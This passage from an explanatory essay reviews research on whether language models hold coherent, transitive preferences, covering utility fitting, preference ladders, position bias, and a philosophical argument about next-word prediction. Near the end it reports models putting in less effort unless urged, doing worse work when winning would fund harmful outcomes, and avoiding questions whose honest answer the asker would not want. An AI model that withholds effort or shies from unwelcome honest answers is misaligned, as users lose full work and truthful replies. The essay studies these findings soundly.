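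One way to test for this is to add up the percentages for the three steps "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of them, so if someone always has a transitive ranking, however often it changes, the total can't exceed 200. This student's total is exactly 200, while Ana's is 300 if her preferences are stable and she never slips.

Other work casts doubt on the rule Tversky had in mind. Birnbaum (2010) analysed individual data from three new tests and found that few people's choices fitted any rule of that family. Butler and Pogrebna found that people do sometimes cycle on lotteries designed to produce cycles. But the evidence that people occasionally contradict themselves is much stronger than the evidence that many of them have a stable cycle.

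### Asking a machine which world it prefers

Language models are easier to test than people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without its earlier answers affecting later ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and required it to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.

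They then fitted a random-utility model, like the one for the tea taster, but with each outcome's utility drawn from a bell curve with its own mean and spread. If the kayak has a mean of 0, $500,000 has a mean of 1, and both have a spread of 1, the language model should take the money 76% of the time.

As models became more capable, fitted utilities predicted more of the choices that the researchers had held back, and cycles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that Felix would produce. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

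They also found that a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict its utilities. In larger models, these predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. This is more interesting than the fit itself for someone who reads decision theory mentalistically, though researchers may be able to read out a quantity that the model doesn't use to choose.

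Mazeika and colleagues describe the larger models' preferences as more complete and more transitive, because these models choose more decisively. But a forced choice can't show completeness, since a model that has to choose can pick an option without ranking it against the other. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of the order of the options. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model uses "A" to express indifference when it has no preference. But a gap like Ben's would produce the same answers. To tell indifference from a gap, we would need to add a small amount to the $3,000 and see whether that settled the choice.

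Later studies have mostly found few cycles too. Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), report transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000. But the models' choices violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option should not change how someone chooses between the first two.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of –0.67. When they chose between pieces of professional work, the trend was weak, and it could easily have been chance once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured an option for being listed first or second. If such a model sees each pair once, in random order, its choices are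 effectively random, so about a quarter of its triples will form cycles. Wang and colleagues count these cycles as incoherence whatever their cause, whereas Mazeika and colleagues would average out the effect of order and treat the model as indifferent. Part of the apparent disagreement about how coherent models are therefore comes from how researchers treat position bias.

### Ladders

Randomly chosen outcomes make an easy test of coherence. Most triples from a list that includes a kayak, half a million dollars and an asteroid strike contain no close decisions, so a chooser with only rough preferences will rarely prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A over B.

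The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a presentation by their laboratory, gives the example of a person being happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt before. People checked the ladders, and a third model, GPT-5.5, had to put the steps in the intended order. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

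The researchers then had the model choose between each step and each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and alternative, this gives a seven-point curve showing how often the model chose each step over the alternative. If the model's preferences are consistent, the curve should never fall as the steps improve.

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, averaged over the configurations with a recorded score. But only 59.5% of the curves never fell. From the third step to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh, GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose the human's happiness over the alligator.

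| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Letting a model reason before it answered raised the score in five of these six cases, most of all for the smallest GPT model. Larger models did not clearly score higher. The middle-sized GPT model did better than the largest, with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that training small models to imitate larger ones may make the small models' values more coherent.

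They also found that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom and most consistent about saving lives. They take this as a sign that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. They may be right, but the evidence is thin, because only one of the 100 ladders was about religion, three were about personal freedom, and four were about life and species.

### How much of this is noise?

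The 59.5% figure sounds worse than it is, because a single fall at any of a curve's six steps makes the whole curve fail. If falls were independent, a model whose curves fell at only one step in twelve would still have about 59% of them with no falls. Ajayi and colleagues also report a less strict measure, how closely the best never-falling curve fits the actual one. The average was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit.

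A fall in the rate is also not always a cycle, although the researchers' presentation describes it as one. Suppose a model chooses the fourth step over the alligator 20 times out of 20 and the fifth step only 15 times. The curve fails, but the model still usually prefers both steps to the alligator. A cycle requires the rate to drop from above a half to below it.

Even then, the model might be like Ben. Many people would have trouble ranking ten minutes of human happiness against the life of an alligator, and making the human slightly happier wouldn't make the choice easier. If a model has no preference between the two but has to answer anyway, it may pick the human at one step and the alligator at the next. The curve then falls, even though the model hasn't gone against any of its preferences.

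The test can also be too lenient. A model that always answered "A" would choose the ladder's option half the time at every step. Its curve would be flat, and because a flat curve never falls, it would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its curves were notably flat, and only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable rise, the lowest figure for any model. Some flat curves are sensible, because an alternative may be better or worse than all seven steps.

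Ordinary random error doesn't seem to be the main cause of the falls. Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer, so asking again usually produces the same reply. They report that models typically chose one side nearly every time, then chose differently when the wording moved up a step. If this is noise, it comes from how a model reacts to particular phrases, and repeating the question won't remove it.

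Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the noise explanation more directly. Suppose a model has a single ranking and every option's utility varies at random, independently and in the same way. Then if it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In a task about which person a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven models and four tasks, they found many more such violations than a single noisy ranking could explain. They still found these violations when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

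This rules out the tea taster's kind of error as a full explanation. Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent, which it may have absorbed from the many people who wrote its training text. In many cases, though not all, a mixture of rankings predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. But the rankings need not be sets of values. The same method found about three rankings in one DeepSeek model's answers about which of two American cities has more people. There is only one correct ranking of cities by population, so the model presumably has several ways of guessing at it.

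Mixtures also fail to explain some results. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. They ran 12 versions of the test, varying the severity of the acts and the order of the options, and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. This gave 60 sets of answers. In 60% of them, the model's more probable answers formed a consistent ranking. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking about once in 400 attempts, so the models were far from random. But only 22% of the sets fitted any mixture of transitive rankings. Such a mixture requires, among other things, that the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to no more than 200%. A single ranking with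 logistic noise would have to meet the same conditions, so in most sets neither explanation fits exactly.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether a ranking existed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may be small, since flipping one close pair is enough to change a ranking of seven items, but others are not. For the model Grok, in one set of acts, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least serious.

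When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of answers, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets that went into it. Averaging can hide even a perfect cycle. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time when the options come in one order, and 20% of the time when they come in the other. The average is then 50% for every pair, which looks like indifference. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so part of the coherence they found may come from the averaging. However, Wasson and colleagues didn't let the models reason before answering, and reasoning usually helped on the ladders.

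### Variance around a target

Some research uses the word "incoherent" for something else. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average answer is 12, so its bias squared is 4. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is also 4. The model's error-incoherence is therefore 4/(4 + 4), or 50%.

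In their tests on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence rose the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question also had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

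Error-incoherence is weak evidence of whether a model's preferences are coherent, because it depends on a target that the experimenter chooses. The same answers would have an error-incoherence of 100% if the right answer in the example were 12, and about 6% if it were 20. Error-incoherence can also rise because a model improves. If bias squared falls from 9 to 1 while the variance stays at 1, the error falls from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 10% to 50%.

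More fundamentally, variance measures how much answers to the same question differ, whereas coherence concerns how answers to different questions fit together. If Ana always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, her choices have no variance, so her error-incoherence is zero whenever an experimenter thinks she chose wrongly. Ben may choose law one day and the clarinet the next. An experimenter who has decided that law is the right answer will find a lot of variance, but Ben has no cyclic preferences and has chosen nothing that he ranks below the alternative. The measure helps predict what kind of accidents to expect from a system with a set task, but it wasn't designed to show whether the system has an aim of its own.

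### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that we can know that language models are incoherent without running experiments. A language model calculates how likely each word is to come next, and its answer depends only on those probabilities. Goldstein says that choosing words this way can't be made to work like choosing what one values most.

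Suppose a language model gives a 40% probability that the ranking ABC of three actions fits the text so far, and 20% each to BCA, CAB and CBA. The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 60%, so "A" is the more likely answer when the choice is between A and B. In the same way, "B" is more likely when the choice is between B and C, and "C" when it is between C and A. If the model always gives the most likely answer, its choices form a cycle every time, and somebody could charge it for each exchange. A model that picked its answers at random with these probabilities would pass the test for shifting transitive rankings, because the three percentages add up to only 180. It would still contradict itself sometimes, because it might draw on different rankings for different questions.

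Goldstein's argument assumes that the model's probabilities respect the meanings of sentences and are spread over enough different rankings. He defends the second assumption by arguing that training rewards a model for matching varied text, so it would be surprising if the model became certain of one answer. But not every spread produces a cycle. If the model gave 0.4 to ABC and 0.3 each to ACB and BAC, its most likely answers would be transitive. The low rates of cycles in several of these studies suggest that spreads that do produce cycles are uncommon when the options differ a lot.

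He also accepts that a model may escape within a single conversation. If it can see that it has already chosen A over B and B over C, it can stick to A when offered C, so the dean would have to make each offer in a fresh conversation to prevent this. Goldstein suggests that we might then treat each conversation as having its own agent, with preferences that settle as the conversation goes on, even if the underlying model has none.

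Goldstein thinks all this makes it doubtful that language models have desires. On many theories, including Davidson's, having desires requires some coherence. People seem to meet this standard because we can explain their behaviour as the pursuit of what they want, plus some noise and a few known biases. He argues that we can better explain a language model's behaviour by saying that it follows its word probabilities.

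I don't find this last step convincing. Word probabilities explain each answer, but the firing of neurons also explains each of Ana's choices, and we don't conclude that she wants nothing. We would still want to know why the probabilities favour one outcome over another in so many different questions. If the best short explanation involves what the outcomes are like, the model at least behaves as though it had a preference.

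### Having values and having consistent ones

A perfectly consistent chooser, like the twitching creature, may have nothing we would call values. If a program always picked whichever outcome came first in the alphabet, its choices would contain no cycles, but they would depend only on how the outcomes were spelled. To find out whether a chooser values happiness, we have to check whether its choices respond to happiness. We can do this with the ladders, but not by counting cycles.

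On that test, some very inconsistent models do surprisingly well. GLM-4.5 Base has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Only 10.1% of its curves never fell, but 87.4% showed a reliable trend, and in 99% of the ladders, knowing how good a step was helped to predict choices the researchers had held back. The model responds to more happiness or less hardship much as Greta responds to rent, though with many more mistakes. Whether a text predictor's leaning amounts to wanting anything is a separate question, but inconsistency doesn't rule it out.

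Consistent preferences may also fail to motivate. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Independent judges preferred work done for an outcome the model ranked high over work done for one it ranked low only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because when the researchers urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

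This is a serious problem for anyone who infers goals from fitted utilities alone. It doesn't show that the models' rankings are meaningless, since a conscientious translator would also do equally good work for a charity she likes and one she only tolerates. Some outcomes did affect the quality of the models' work. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. That might reflect a value or a habit of refusing learned in training, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

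The models that Wang and colleagues tested had more at stake, but only in the sense that they had to do whatever they chose. They were strongly averse to questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Other things being equal, they would choose such a question over one without that feature only about 14% of the time. All 20 models showed this aversion, including those whose choices formed the most cycles.
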